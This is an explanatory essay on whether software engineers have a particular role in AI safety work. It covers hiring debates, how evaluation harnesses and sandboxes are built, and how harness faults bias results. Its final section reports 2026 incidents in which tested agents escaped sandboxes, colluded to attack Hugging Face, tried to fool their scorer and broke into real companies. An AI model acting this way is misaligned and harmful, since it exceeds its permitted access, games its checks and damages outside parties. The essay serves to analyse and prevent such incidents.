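# Do software engineers have a particular role in AI safety work?

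## What is being asked, and how did the question arise?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Software engineers design, build, test and run software, with or without training in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Safety organisations employ programmers, as nearly every organisation does. But since about 2018, people in the field have argued over whether engineers bring something that researchers and policy staff can't supply themselves, and whether the field has too few engineers.

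The answer probably varies across the field. Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at the research group Google Brain, explained why in Wiblin and Harris's *PhD or programming?* (2018), a podcast interview for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. She described AI safety as a community of people who like the phrase "AI safety" but work in fields with little in common. Proving theorems about rational choice takes quite different skills from checking whether tiny changes to a picture make a classifier mislabel it.

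### Who does what

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They set up a program with a very large number of adjustable values, give it data or let it act, and have an algorithm change the values until the results score well. The finished product is called a model. Much of the difficulty lies in deciding how to score the results. For example, OpenAI's safety team wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, and found it surprisingly hard to write a formula for a good one. So people watched two clips at a time and picked the better attempt. After a few hundred such choices, the system had learned what they wanted, as Daniel Ziegler of that team explained in the same interview.

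A researcher on such a team picks the question and proposes the method. One idea the team was working on in 2018 starts with a person who has ten minutes to answer a hard question and may hand sub-questions to other people, who work under the same rules. The researchers hoped to train a model to imitate the whole tree of answers. Ziegler was the team's first research engineer, someone who builds and runs experiments and often helps to design them. He turned proposals like this one into working code, ran it under many different settings, fixed what broke and decided what to try next. The two jobs overlap. Ziegler guessed that about 75% of what a machine learning researcher does is the same as what an engineer does, and that the rest is reading the literature and thinking up new directions. BlueDot Impact's *I'm an experienced SWE*, a guide from an organisation that runs AI safety courses,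 divides the work in the same way but warns that the mix of research and engineering under a given job title varies widely between employers.

Other engineers don't work on experiments. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, AI Safety* is for someone to build and maintain the systems that detect abuse of the company's products and moderate their content. Security engineers protect models and results from people who shouldn't have them. They do this because, according to 80,000 Hours' *Software engineering* (2022), a finding that helps make AI safer can often also help someone build unsafe AI faster. A typical task would be deciding who may open the files from an experiment with such a finding, and making sure nobody else can.

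Policy staff work on the rules and institutions around the technology. Olsson spent perhaps a fifth of her time on policy and outreach, which included helping to work out what training Google's employees would need to follow the company's security and privacy principles.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To find out whether a model can break into computers, for example, testers prepare a practice machine with a known weakness. A program called an evaluation harness gives the model its task, runs the commands the model writes, and records and scores the outcome. The test runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching outside systems. If the sandbox has a flaw, a practice attack can reach real systems. Deciding what to test takes a researcher's judgement, but somebody also has to write and maintain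 the software for the harness and the sandbox.

### Three claims behind one phrase

People who say that engineers have a particular role in AI safety may mean that engineers are scarce. This is a claim about the labour market, so whether it is true can change from year to year. Vacancies that stay open for months would support it.

They may mean that some safety work is engineering by nature. A sandbox needs someone who knows how programs escape from sandboxes, and this remains so however many people apply for the job. (A hospital with a long queue of applicants for its nursing posts still needs nurses.)

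People who ask this question may instead mean that those who build a system have duties that others lack. This is a moral claim, so hiring statistics can't settle it. If it is true, it applies even to an engineer at an AI company who has never met the safety team.

People easily confuse these claims. An engineer who hears that safety research involves a lot of engineering may conclude that the field needs her. But if three equally good candidates could take her place, her counterfactual contribution, the difference she makes compared with what would have happened without her, is small. Someone else may hear that vacancies attract hundreds of applicants and wrongly conclude that the work can't really be engineering. Up to 2022, the public argument was nearly all about scarcity, and people used the nature of the work to explain it. Engineers' duties were hardly discussed, although Olsson remarked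 in 2018 that an ordinary software engineer on Google's cloud products could have a say in what the company thought good to build and release.

### Too many engineers, or too few

The argument over whether there are enough software engineers is older than the argument about AI. It began in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members were programmers. Todd (2016), in *Is the community short of software engineers after all?*, wrote that software engineering often seemed the most over-represented career in the community, and that 80,000 Hours had been steering people away from it for that reason. Yet five organisations, including 80,000 Hours, were trying to hire engineers who shared the movement's aims, and Todd didn't think any had found it easy. None of the five was an AI safety group, and they included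 a payments company and a charity that gives cash to poor households.

At about the same time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, started to look for programmers. MIRI was known for mathematical theory, but in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* it announced that it wanted to explore some ideas through implementation and was interested in "exceptional software engineers". MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the goal as "deconfusion", which means finding concepts clear enough to state the problem properly, and added that its staff were not particularly focused on deep neural networks, the layered learning programs behind most recent progress in AI. Even so, its new lines of research required "building software systems and infrastructure", according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019). MIRI was therefore looking for engineers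 two years before the experiments that people usually credit with creating the demand. It is hard for an outsider to judge how much those engineers contributed, because in 2018 MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private by default.

By November 2018 there was enough hiring for a survey of the openings. Olsson wrote one as part of a guide for engineers, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), and sorted the jobs by whether they called for experience in machine learning. Three employers had openings that did not:

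- OpenAI's safety team wanted a software engineer to build, among other things, the interfaces through which people give feedback during training.
- MIRI wanted software engineers.
- Ought, a small research organisation studying how machine learning could help people to reason, wanted engineers who liked functional programming and compilers.

Google's AI division, DeepMind, OpenAI's safety team, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had openings for people who could already implement machine learning algorithms. All of them required strong software skills. Olsson's benchmark was the ability to pass an engineering interview at Google.

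These teams were small, so a single hire could matter a good deal. Ziegler thought that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the safety team would have had one fewer research engineer for at least half a year. He also said that he took over work from two researchers, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, which gave them more time to think about the design of their methods. This is one employee's view of his own usefulness, four months into the job, but it is specific and describes a real bottleneck, an input whose shortage most limits what a team can produce.

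Two months later, Jeff Kaufman, a programmer in Boston, stated the puzzle more clearly in *Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply* (2019). He observed that effective altruism had many programmers who wanted more useful work, yet programming jobs at the organisations they admired stayed open for a long time. He had emailed a short survey to 40 people, mostly engineers. About 30% (12 people) were interested in moving to more valuable work, and another 40% (16 people) were potentially interested.

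Kaufman considered several possible explanations. The jobs might be in the wrong cities, or they might pay less than large technology companies do, or seem to. Parents of young children might not want to leave a secure employer for a less stable one. Some programmers cared about global poverty while the good openings were in AI safety, and some were surely good enough but didn't believe it when an advertisement asked for extremely strong skills. He also considered that the employers wanted extraordinary talent and most candidates fell short, but he wasn't convinced that this was the full explanation, because he knew engineers at Google, itself a demanding employer, who were looking to move.

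Forty replies aren't enough to tell which of these guesses is right. But Kaufman's post does show that "shortage" has at least two meanings, a lack of people who want the work and a lack of people whom an employer would hire and who could take the job. Much of the disagreement since 2019 is between people who are each right about one of these meanings.

### Jones's argument

In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. Eighteen months later Andy Jones, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, published the essay that did most to fix the terms of the debate, Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021). Laid out as premises and a conclusion, his reasoning runs like this:

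1. AI safety has acquired an experimental branch. Some of the faults that people fear in future, more powerful systems may already be present in GPT-3, and solving them there may help to solve them later.
2. Experiments on a real model of this kind need a great deal of custom software, from hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code.
3. Until very recently, few people in AI safety had invested in the skill of handling software on that scale.
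4. Engineers are therefore the bottleneck. Anthropic would always like more researchers and operations staff, but a shortage of great engineers is what limits its safety work, and several other safety organisations feel the same.

In the older way of working, a researcher writes a quick prototype and passes it to engineers to tidy up. Jones also argued that with large models the prototype itself needs serious engineering, so engineers have to be involved from the start. Anthropic kept no hard distinction between researchers and engineers, and he thought it was disappearing at every industry lab he knew.

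Jones suggested that engineers test themselves by asking whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library. A library is shared code that other programs use, and his example was PyTorch. He liked this test because it was close to what he and his colleagues did all day. It requires no doctorate or publications. The second part of the test was to give their thoughts on AI and the future, and a nuanced answer was enough to pass.

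The argument's opening premise overstates the contrast with the past. Jones wrote that before GPT-3 people could only predict what might go wrong, but OpenAI's safety team had its backflipping robot by 2018, and Ziegler was already saying that the team was trying to scale things up and could use more engineering effort. The change was in the size of the models and, with it, the amount of software around them. This weaker claim is still enough to support the premise about custom code.

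The conclusion follows less clearly. The world has millions of software engineers, so a shortage of them in AI safety is a bottleneck only if those outside are slow to enter the field, or if employers won't hire most of those who apply. Jones partly addresses this when he says that Anthropic lacks "aligned engineering talent", meaning engineers who share its concern with safety. *AI Safety Subproblems for Software Engineering Researchers* (2023), a short manuscript, reports a literature review which suggests that discussions of AI safety were uncommon at the venues where software engineering researchers publish, which is some sign that the two fields had little contact. The conclusion also requires that nothing else was scarcer, and Jones's evidence for that is his own experience and his conversations with other organisations.

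Jones was also recruiting. Six days after the essay appeared, he called it a "long-form pitch for the role" in a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning (Jones, 2021, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*). That is a reason for more caution about the wider claim that the whole field was short of engineers, though not for disbelieving him about Anthropic's vacancies, since an employer knows which posts it can't fill.

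Some parts of the argument have aged faster than others. The premise about missing skills describes the field in 2020 and 2021, and needs fresh evidence to support it now. Later surveys of what safety teams lack provide direct evidence about the claimed bottleneck. The argument also assumes that building a lot of software takes a lot of engineers. This seemed obvious in 2021, but coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code with little human help, could change that.

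### How people took it

Readers who replied to Jones raised the 2019 puzzle again. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had just received 500 applications for a machine learning training course with room for 30, and had told those it rejected that many of them seemed very promising and competent. One self-taught web programmer wrote that four years of trying to get into AI safety had been frustrating, because people in the field kept announcing an emergency while hinting that only a 99th-percentile programmer living near San Francisco could help. Several others were willing to help but couldn't move, and Jones confirmed that Anthropic required people to work in person. The 500 applications show interest, not readiness for the job, so they don't refute Jones, but they do make it hard to believe that the field had failed to attract people.

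Another reader asked why anyone should expect the work to reduce the risk at all, given the view that OpenAI might have increased it. That objection applies no matter how scarce engineers are.

In February 2022, Benjamin Hilton published 80,000 Hours' full review of software engineering as a career. Six years earlier, the organisation had been steering people towards other careers. Hilton found a shortage of software engineers in cutting-edge AI safety research, and the experts he consulted expected engineering to remain a key bottleneck for many years. He also noted that a single experiment on a very large model can cost millions of dollars, so an engineer who makes experiments even slightly more efficient saves a lot of money. He still rated the career only "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit. He thought that probably only a small proportion of exceptional programmers would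 have a highly significant impact, and warned that engineers might accidentally increase the danger by speeding up AI development in general.

The review's support for Jones is less independent than it looks. Jones is the first person Hilton thanks for discussions and comments, and the review repeats his test about machine learning libraries almost word for word. That same month, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's old guide saying that the need for engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and gave Jones's essay as the example. By early 2022, an engineer could find several pages that agreed with one another, but much of that agreement came from one person at one company.

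Such an engineer might still not know what the job was like. In *Concerns about AI safety career change*, an experienced programmer and consultant in Japan describes reading about the field for about 15 hours and ending up with more questions than before. The programmer had trouble finding accounts by working engineers, and couldn't tell whether applicants had to live in the United States or whether anyone wanted front-end skills (building the part of a program that users see).

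Ought answered the question about front-end skills, at least, in a November 2022 essay that extended Jones's claim from great engineers to great "product builders", including web developers, designers and product managers. Ought was working on a method related to the sub-question idea from OpenAI's safety team, in which a system reaches an answer through many small steps that a person can inspect. The record of those steps can be very large and tangled, so someone has to design a display that shows the overall structure and still lets a user examine any single step. Ought had released a tool for this and wanted front-end developers to improve it. It also wanted engineers to build a software layer to record every exchange between its product and the models behind it. With some thousands of recorded examples, it could train a new model to do in a single step what had taken a slow chain of them.

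None of these tasks required a background in machine learning, and Ought's case for them relies much less on scarcity than Jones's does. It argues that part of making AI safe is inherently product work. Ought was hiring too, and its argument depends on a technical bet that a system whose reasoning people can follow is safer than one that only delivers answers, and that such a system can be made good enough for people to want to use it.

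## What do engineers do in safety work, and which of their skills carry over?

Evaluations are a good example of engineers' work in AI safety, because nearly every part of an evaluation is software and a fault in any part can change the result. Many teams build theirs with Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. According to the *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation has three parts: a dataset of tasks, a solver that produces an answer to each task, and a scorer that grades the answers.

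### One evaluation from start to finish

A team testing whether a model can break into computers first needs tasks. These often come from "capture the flag", a game in which security specialists break into a practice machine and look for a hidden string of text, the flag. A researcher decides whether success at this game is good evidence about real attacks, how hard the tasks should be and what to tell the model. An engineer turns each task into a record that the software can read, containing the instructions, the files for the practice machine and the correct flag. The engineer also checks that someone can solve the task.

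The engineer then sets up the harness. In Inspect's own example, the solver is a loop in which the model reasons about the situation, issues a command, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer. Inspect supplies the loop, and the engineer connects it to the model and the tools. The researcher decides which tools the model gets and how many answers it may submit. The example allows three, which makes the test easier than allowing only one.

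The sandbox in this example is a Docker container, which has its own files and programs. The engineer builds it, gives it enough memory and closes off the routes to real systems. That last step went wrong in several tests in 2026. Whether the model should have internet access is partly a research decision, since a real attacker would have it.

Then the team runs the model many times. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes running each of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench ten times, for a total of 400 attempts, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. In a run this large, something usually breaks, such as the connection to the model or a container. A model can also get stuck on a task it is unlikely to finish, so the institute's *Setting Limits* recommends a cap on time, messages, tokens or cost.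 The researcher chooses the number of repeats and how much effort to allow for each attempt. The engineer runs the attempts in parallel, decides how many errors to tolerate before stopping, and recovers the finished work after a crash.

Inspect logs each attempt, and the scorer grades what the attempt produced. Finding a flag in an answer is easy, but mathematics is harder to mark because "2x+3" and "3+2x" are the same answer written differently. The scorer may therefore use a second model to check whether they match. That model can also fail, by returning something the software can't read as a grade.

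The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* separates a wrong answer from a broken measurement. Take four attempts: one right, one wrong, one in which the scoring code crashes and one with an unreadable grade. If the run continues, Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, reports an accuracy of 50%, because only the first two count. Another setting makes Inspect score whatever an attempt had produced when it crashed. Under that setting, if the third attempt had instead crashed while the model was still working, and its unfinished answer was wrong, accuracy would be one in three. Either setting can be right, because a crash may be a fair failure that the model caused or may have nothing to do with the model. The researcher has to decide which crashes should count as failures, and the engineer has to build software that can distinguish them from the rest.

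The last step is analysis. Dubois and colleagues read some of the logs after models scored unexpectedly low on their cybersecurity tasks. In several attempts the model had declined to take a key step, often calling it "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. They searched all the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" and found a few more cases, but the search missed refusals that were worded differently. A researcher who wants to measure ability can't just report a score lowered by refusals, because the model might do better for someone who got round them.

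Logs can also reveal faults in the test itself. Dubois and colleagues report that error messages in a benchmark called AgentHarm contained the full path of the evaluation's files. The path included a folder named "benchmark", which showed the model that it was being tested. Nobody noticed until later. An engineer might well have thought the path harmless, since printing file paths in error messages is normal practice.

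### What a fault in the harness costs

In an invented example, a model's true success rate on one kind of task is 30%, and a team tests it on 200 such tasks. The model should solve about 60, but chance will move the result a little. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points, so the team will usually measure a success rate between 24% and 36%.

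Now suppose a fault in the harness makes 20% of runs crash, regardless of how the model was doing, and the software counts every crash as a failure. The model can succeed only in the 80% of runs that finish, so the expected result is 0.8 × 30% = 24%. The fault lowers the expected result by 6 points, as much as the sampling error.

The team could halve the sampling error by testing on 800 tasks, but the fault would still lower the score by 6 points. If the team is testing for a dangerous ability, the fault makes the model look safer than it is.

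Leaving out the crashed runs would fix the result in this example, though it would also shrink the sample. It wouldn't work in every case. If all 40 crashes had happened on tasks that the model was going to fail anyway, counting them as failures would have given the right answer, 30%, and leaving them out would have given 60 out of 160, or 37.5%. Somebody has to look at the crashed runs to find out which case applies.

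Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a case in which the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out at a computer's command line, didn't match the official ones. Anthropic's system killed any container that exceeded its memory allowance, even briefly. The company then ran the same model on the same tasks under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of runs to fail under strict limits and 0.5% with no limits.

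Relaxing the limits to three times the stated allowance removed most of these errors, but the scores hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, scores rose faster than errors fell, because the extra memory let the model solve tasks in ways it couldn't before, such as installing large packages of ready-made code. The score rose by 6 points between the strictest and loosest settings.

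So the invented example is too pessimistic about crashes, since real ones don't always happen at random. But Anthropic's result also makes it harder to divide the work between engineers and researchers, because a memory limit, which looks like a technical setting, turned out to be part of what the test measured. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processors and memory for each task in version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

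Engineers also affect how many experiments a team can afford. With $900,000, a team can run 90 experiments at $10,000 each (these figures are invented too). If an engineer cuts the cost of each by 10%, the same money buys 100, about 11% more. The number of experiments rises faster than the savings, and halving the cost doubles it. BlueDot suggests in its advice to experienced engineers that better scheduling and memory management could raise the use of a team's GPUs, the chips that models run on, from 30% to 90%. If chips were the whole cost, that would triple the number of experiments.

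Some savings are much simpler. The institute's *Scoring Workflow* explains that Inspect can store a model's answers and grade them later, so a team that finds a bug in its scorer doesn't have to pay for the answers again.

Cheaper experiments help only if cost was limiting the team. A reader of Ought's essay *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* made a similar point, that engineers and product managers add much only if someone already has safety work that needs doing at scale. Otherwise, a single researcher with a little support might do nearly as well. I think this objection is right for small theoretical projects but much weaker for evaluations, which already involve hundreds of attempts per model.

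### Work beyond evaluations

Work on large-scale training and data systems is closest to what Jones had in mind in 2021. A researcher may want to know whether a safety method that works on 1,000 examples and one chip still works on millions of examples and many machines. The engineer splits the job across the machines, keeps it running when one fails, and feeds it data that no longer fits in memory. For one such role, Anthropic prefers people who know GPUs, operating system internals and Kubernetes, which is software for running programs across many computers.

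Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Researchers record the numbers that pass between a model's layers, change some of them and see how the output changes. Writing the code for this from scratch can take hours, and according to BlueDot an open-source tool called TransformerLens cuts that to minutes. The largest models are harder to study because they are too big for one chip and too valuable to share freely. Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to give its interpretability researchers secure, private and easy-to-use access to its most advanced models. Security and ease of use conflict, and researchers who find the secure route too slow will be tempted to work around it.

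Monitoring deployed models is the safety work closest to ordinary commercial software engineering. Engineers on Anthropic's Safeguards team build systems that look for unwanted behaviour by the businesses using its models. The systems can act automatically or pass cases to human analysts, and the team tells researchers about patterns of abuse so that they can train the next model to resist them. The company asks for at least five years in software engineering, preferably spent working on spam, fraud or abuse. It was still recruiting for this work last summer, when it advertised a senior post, *Staff Software Engineer, Safeguards* (2026).

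Other engineers build tools only for researchers, such as displays for reading logs or comparing experiments. BlueDot advises these engineers to treat the researchers as customers by repeating one of their published experiments, finding out which parts are frustrating, and asking why some researchers avoid existing tools. Engineers who skip these steps can easily build a well-made tool that nobody uses.

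### Which skills carry over

Some skills transfer almost unchanged. The experienced engineers whom 80,000 Hours consulted for its 2022 review recommended distributed systems (programs spread over many machines), numerical systems and security. A large evaluation is itself a distributed system, with hundreds of containers and a remote model that may stop responding at any moment. Testing skills carry over because a scorer is a program, and an engineer can check it on answers known to be right and wrong before any model is given the tasks. Engineers also need to debug and to read large codebases, since much of the work is in code that other people wrote in a hurry. For example, when an AI company changes the software that gives outsiders access to its model, engineers at the UK institute may have to work out why Inspect has stopped working in the middle of a test.

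Security skills carry over too, and a generalist can learn them. The UK AI Security Institute wants "a genuinely good engineer who thinks adversarially" for its security engineering team, and expects that person to deepen their knowledge of security on the job.

Engineering skills that carry over to safety work can bring unsuitable habits with them. Retrying a failed request is good practice on a website, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors* warns that it can bias an evaluation, because the attempts that crash may differ from those that don't. Suppose a model succeeds 30% of the time and half of its failing attempts end in a crash. If the harness retries each crashed attempt once, the measured success rate rises to about 40% (30% plus 30% of the 35% that crashed), which is 10 points too high even though the code works as intended.

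To avoid this, engineers need to learn some statistics and experimental design. Someone who treats the 400 attempts at 40 Cybench tasks as 400 independent results, with a success rate of 30%, will report an interval of about ±4.5 points. But if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the repeats add no information. The test then has only 40 independent results for estimating performance on similar tasks, and the interval is about ±14 points. By default, Inspect averages the repeats of each task before it calculates accuracy. It can also allow for groups of related tasks, as the institute's *Scoring Metrics* explains, but only if the person setting up the evaluation knows to turn this on.

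Experimental design includes changing one thing at a time, as Anthropic did with its memory limits, and deciding before the run what result would change the team's mind. Engineers who have tested two versions of a web page on live users already know part of this. They also need to know some machine learning, though how much depends on the job.

Engineering experience doesn't supply research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, a job advertisement with a June 2026 deadline, lists separate requirements for the two roles on the institute's Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models can still be trusted. The institute expects scientists to have good research taste, write research proposals and find the holes in claims about safety, while engineers are expected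 to build systems that speed up the whole team and to understand what scientists need. It also welcomes people who are between the two roles, so an engineer can develop taste there, presumably by working alongside people who have it.

Engineers also lack knowledge of institutions. The same team reviews safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and explains its findings to government officials. An engineer may know why a test is unreliable but not which official to tell, or when a company will make its decision.

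This sorting relies on what employers and advisers ask for. Evidence of how engineers with different backgrounds perform on the job would be better.

### Is a background in machine learning necessary?

BlueDot tells engineers that they can contribute "even without deep ML expertise", and 80,000 Hours wrote in 2022 that moving into safety work without explicit machine learning experience was easier than it had previously thought. These claims are typical, and they are weaker than saying that no background is needed. Recent job advertisements, some of them undated, support them for some kinds of work and contradict them for others.

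Some advertisements for engineering jobs don't require a machine learning background. The clearest example is the UK AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* advertisement, for the team that builds Inspect. It requires experience with production code, Python, communication and teamwork, and lists experience of running machine learning systems only as an extra, alongside cloud infrastructure and cybersecurity. For a post building tools for researchers, Anthropic wants modern web skills and a record of making applications that people like to use, and treats a machine learning background as a bonus. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, says deep expertise in machine learning is "welcome but not required" for a post that combines AI with offensive security.

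Posts inside research teams, by contrast, require some background in machine learning or AI research. Engineers on the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team must know a machine learning library such as PyTorch and have worked with large language models at scale. A research engineer on the institute's societal impacts team may come from data engineering or web development, but must know enough machine learning to understand recent papers. For interpretability, Anthropic asks for five to ten or more years of experience building software and some experience contributing to AI research.

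BlueDot's warning about job titles applies to Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals*, which sounds like a general programming job. The person hired will test an AI agent that investigates misuse of Claude, Anthropic's model, and will design experiments and assemble datasets of real abuse. The job requires experience with language models.

So an engineer with no machine learning experience can realistically apply for work on shared infrastructure, security and researchers' tools, and probably on abuse detection. For most jobs that involve running experiments on models, she will need to learn some machine learning first. These jobs often require practical experience rather than a degree, and the Model Transparency team accepts building software around a language model as one kind of relevant experience. Job advertisements are an imperfect guide to who will be hired. Employers often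 encourage people to apply without meeting every criterion, as the UK institute does, but an applicant who meets only the minimum may lose to one who also has the optional qualifications.

BlueDot advises learning just enough for a particular project rather than first spending hundreds of hours on machine learning. For example, an engineer might repeat a published experiment with one variable changed, or check whether a safety technique that worked on one company's model also works on another's. BlueDot recommends deep expertise only for people who want to invent new training methods or interpretability techniques, or to lead a line of research. The advice comes from someone outside both engineering and safety research who relied on the experience of people in the field, but the advertisements are mostly consistent with it.

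BlueDot's suggestion to start by adding a benchmark to Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made tests, is out of date. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, the maintainers now accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance. Newcomers can still publish an evaluation elsewhere and list it in the project's register, or report a fault in an existing one, with logs as evidence.

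## Could better engineering have prevented the breaches during AI tests in 2026?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other people's computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic had run their evaluations without the safeguards that come with their products, to find out the full extent of what the models could do.

### What happened

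The largest attack hit Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In early July, OpenAI was testing many agents (models that act over many steps) in sandboxes meant to have no internet access. Some of them got out, and between 11 and 13 July they took over parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never intended to release. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about its own network on 19 July and connected the break-in with its agents the next day.

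Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research then spent six days in total at OpenAI, studying what the agents had done. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood Research, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. Their effort was pointless because OpenAI's scoring program didn't include the check they were trying to get around.

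OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the six runs it found in which a model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. All six used test environments from Irregular, an outside firm that specialises in such tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that its target was real and stopped. In September, Anthropic added a fourth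 incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

Irregular's other clients had similar problems. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August, a model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). A day later, Meta acknowledged that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google also had a case tied to Irregular. Irregular attributed the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases to the same fault in its test environment. It wouldn't tell Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) whether the fault had affected any other clients.

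### How safety engineers think about accidents

System safety engineering developed around aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who run it and the organisation that employs them. A system can hurt someone even when every part does what its designer intended, because the parts can interact in ways nobody planned.

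The best-known example involving software is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold to hospitals. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened. The machine could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. If the target was not in place, the strong beam could hit the patient directly. At a hospital in Texas, this could happen if an operator typed the wrong mode and corrected it within about eight seconds, because one part of the program missed the correction. The screen then showed "Malfunction 54", which the operators' manual didn't explain. The machine stopped so often for trivial reasons that operators had got used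 to pressing a key to continue.

A programming error was part of the cause. The older Therac-20 contained the same error but hurt nobody, because separate electrical safety devices kept the beam from firing. The manufacturer left those devices out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, yet its safety analysis ignored possible software errors. When hospitals reported injuries, the company replied that the machine couldn't have caused them. After one accident it blamed a switch, although it never reproduced the fault, and announced that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. More overdoses followed. A different programming error caused the last one, after the error behind the Texas accidents had been found. Leveson and Turner concluded that correcting errors one at a time had not made the machine safe.

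### A hazard analysis of the misconfigured tests

In a hazard analysis, the analyst first names the losses, meaning the outcomes that nobody is willing to accept. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are conditions of the system that can lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. For each hazard, the analyst lists the controls that should prevent it, asks how each control could be missing, wrong, late or ignored, and writes constraints that the system must obey.

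In the tests that Irregular built, the loss is harm to an outsider, for example when a model reads the customer data of a company that never agreed to take part. The hazard is that a model instructed to attack can reach a real system. Attacking can't itself be the hazard, because it is the purpose of the test. The table applies this analysis to Anthropic's three July cases. The constraints come from the rules for testing partners in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), while the entries on who should have noticed are a judgement about who was best placed to do so.

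| Control | What was missing or wrong | Who should have noticed | Added constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The test machines had live internet access | Irregular before the first run, and Anthropic before accepting the environment | No internet access by default, and a check before every evaluation |
| Instructions | The prompt denied that there was internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag | Whoever at Anthropic approved the prompt | State the targets, permitted actions and boundaries as instructions |
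| The task | Some models couldn't reach the fictional target, and one target had a real company's name | Irregular's task designers | Confirm that a model can solve the task in principle |
| Monitoring | Nobody was watching these runs in a way that could stop them | Anthropic and Irregular, during the runs | Monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that leaves its scope |

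A check that fictional company names don't match real websites would take little effort to add, and would be especially worthwhile because such a match was also part of OpenAI's Irregular case.

All four controls depended on the belief that the environment was sealed. If nothing outside can be attacked, the prompt doesn't need to put anything off limits, and reading a sample of transcripts afterwards seems careful enough. The models reasoned from the same belief because Anthropic had told them the environment was sealed. Safety engineers call this a common cause failure. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, both barriers will fail together about once in 10,000 runs. If a single mistake disables both, they will fail together once in 100 runs, and the second barrier adds nothing. Anthropic reached much the same view by the end of August, when it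 wrote that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence.

Reading transcripts afterwards was a poor substitute for checking the connection, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read a random 1% of the transcripts, its chance of including at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been about 47%. Trying to open an outside web page from each test machine before the first run would probably have exposed the problem in minutes.

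### Was it the engineering, or the models and the managers?

On one reading, these breaches were failures of configuration, isolation and monitoring, which competent engineers prevent. The Irregular cases support this reading best, because no model had to break out of anything. Even after Anthropic took a much harsher view of its models' behaviour, it believed that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Anthropic was also slow to find the incidents. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest of the three July cases went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The January incident went undetected until August.

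But the cause was probably not a lack of competent engineers. Irregular builds such tests for a living, and Anthropic employs many good programmers. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies. Each could have tested the connection, but apparently neither thought that was its job. A hazard analysis is good at finding this kind of gap between organisations, which an excellent programmer working on one side may never see.

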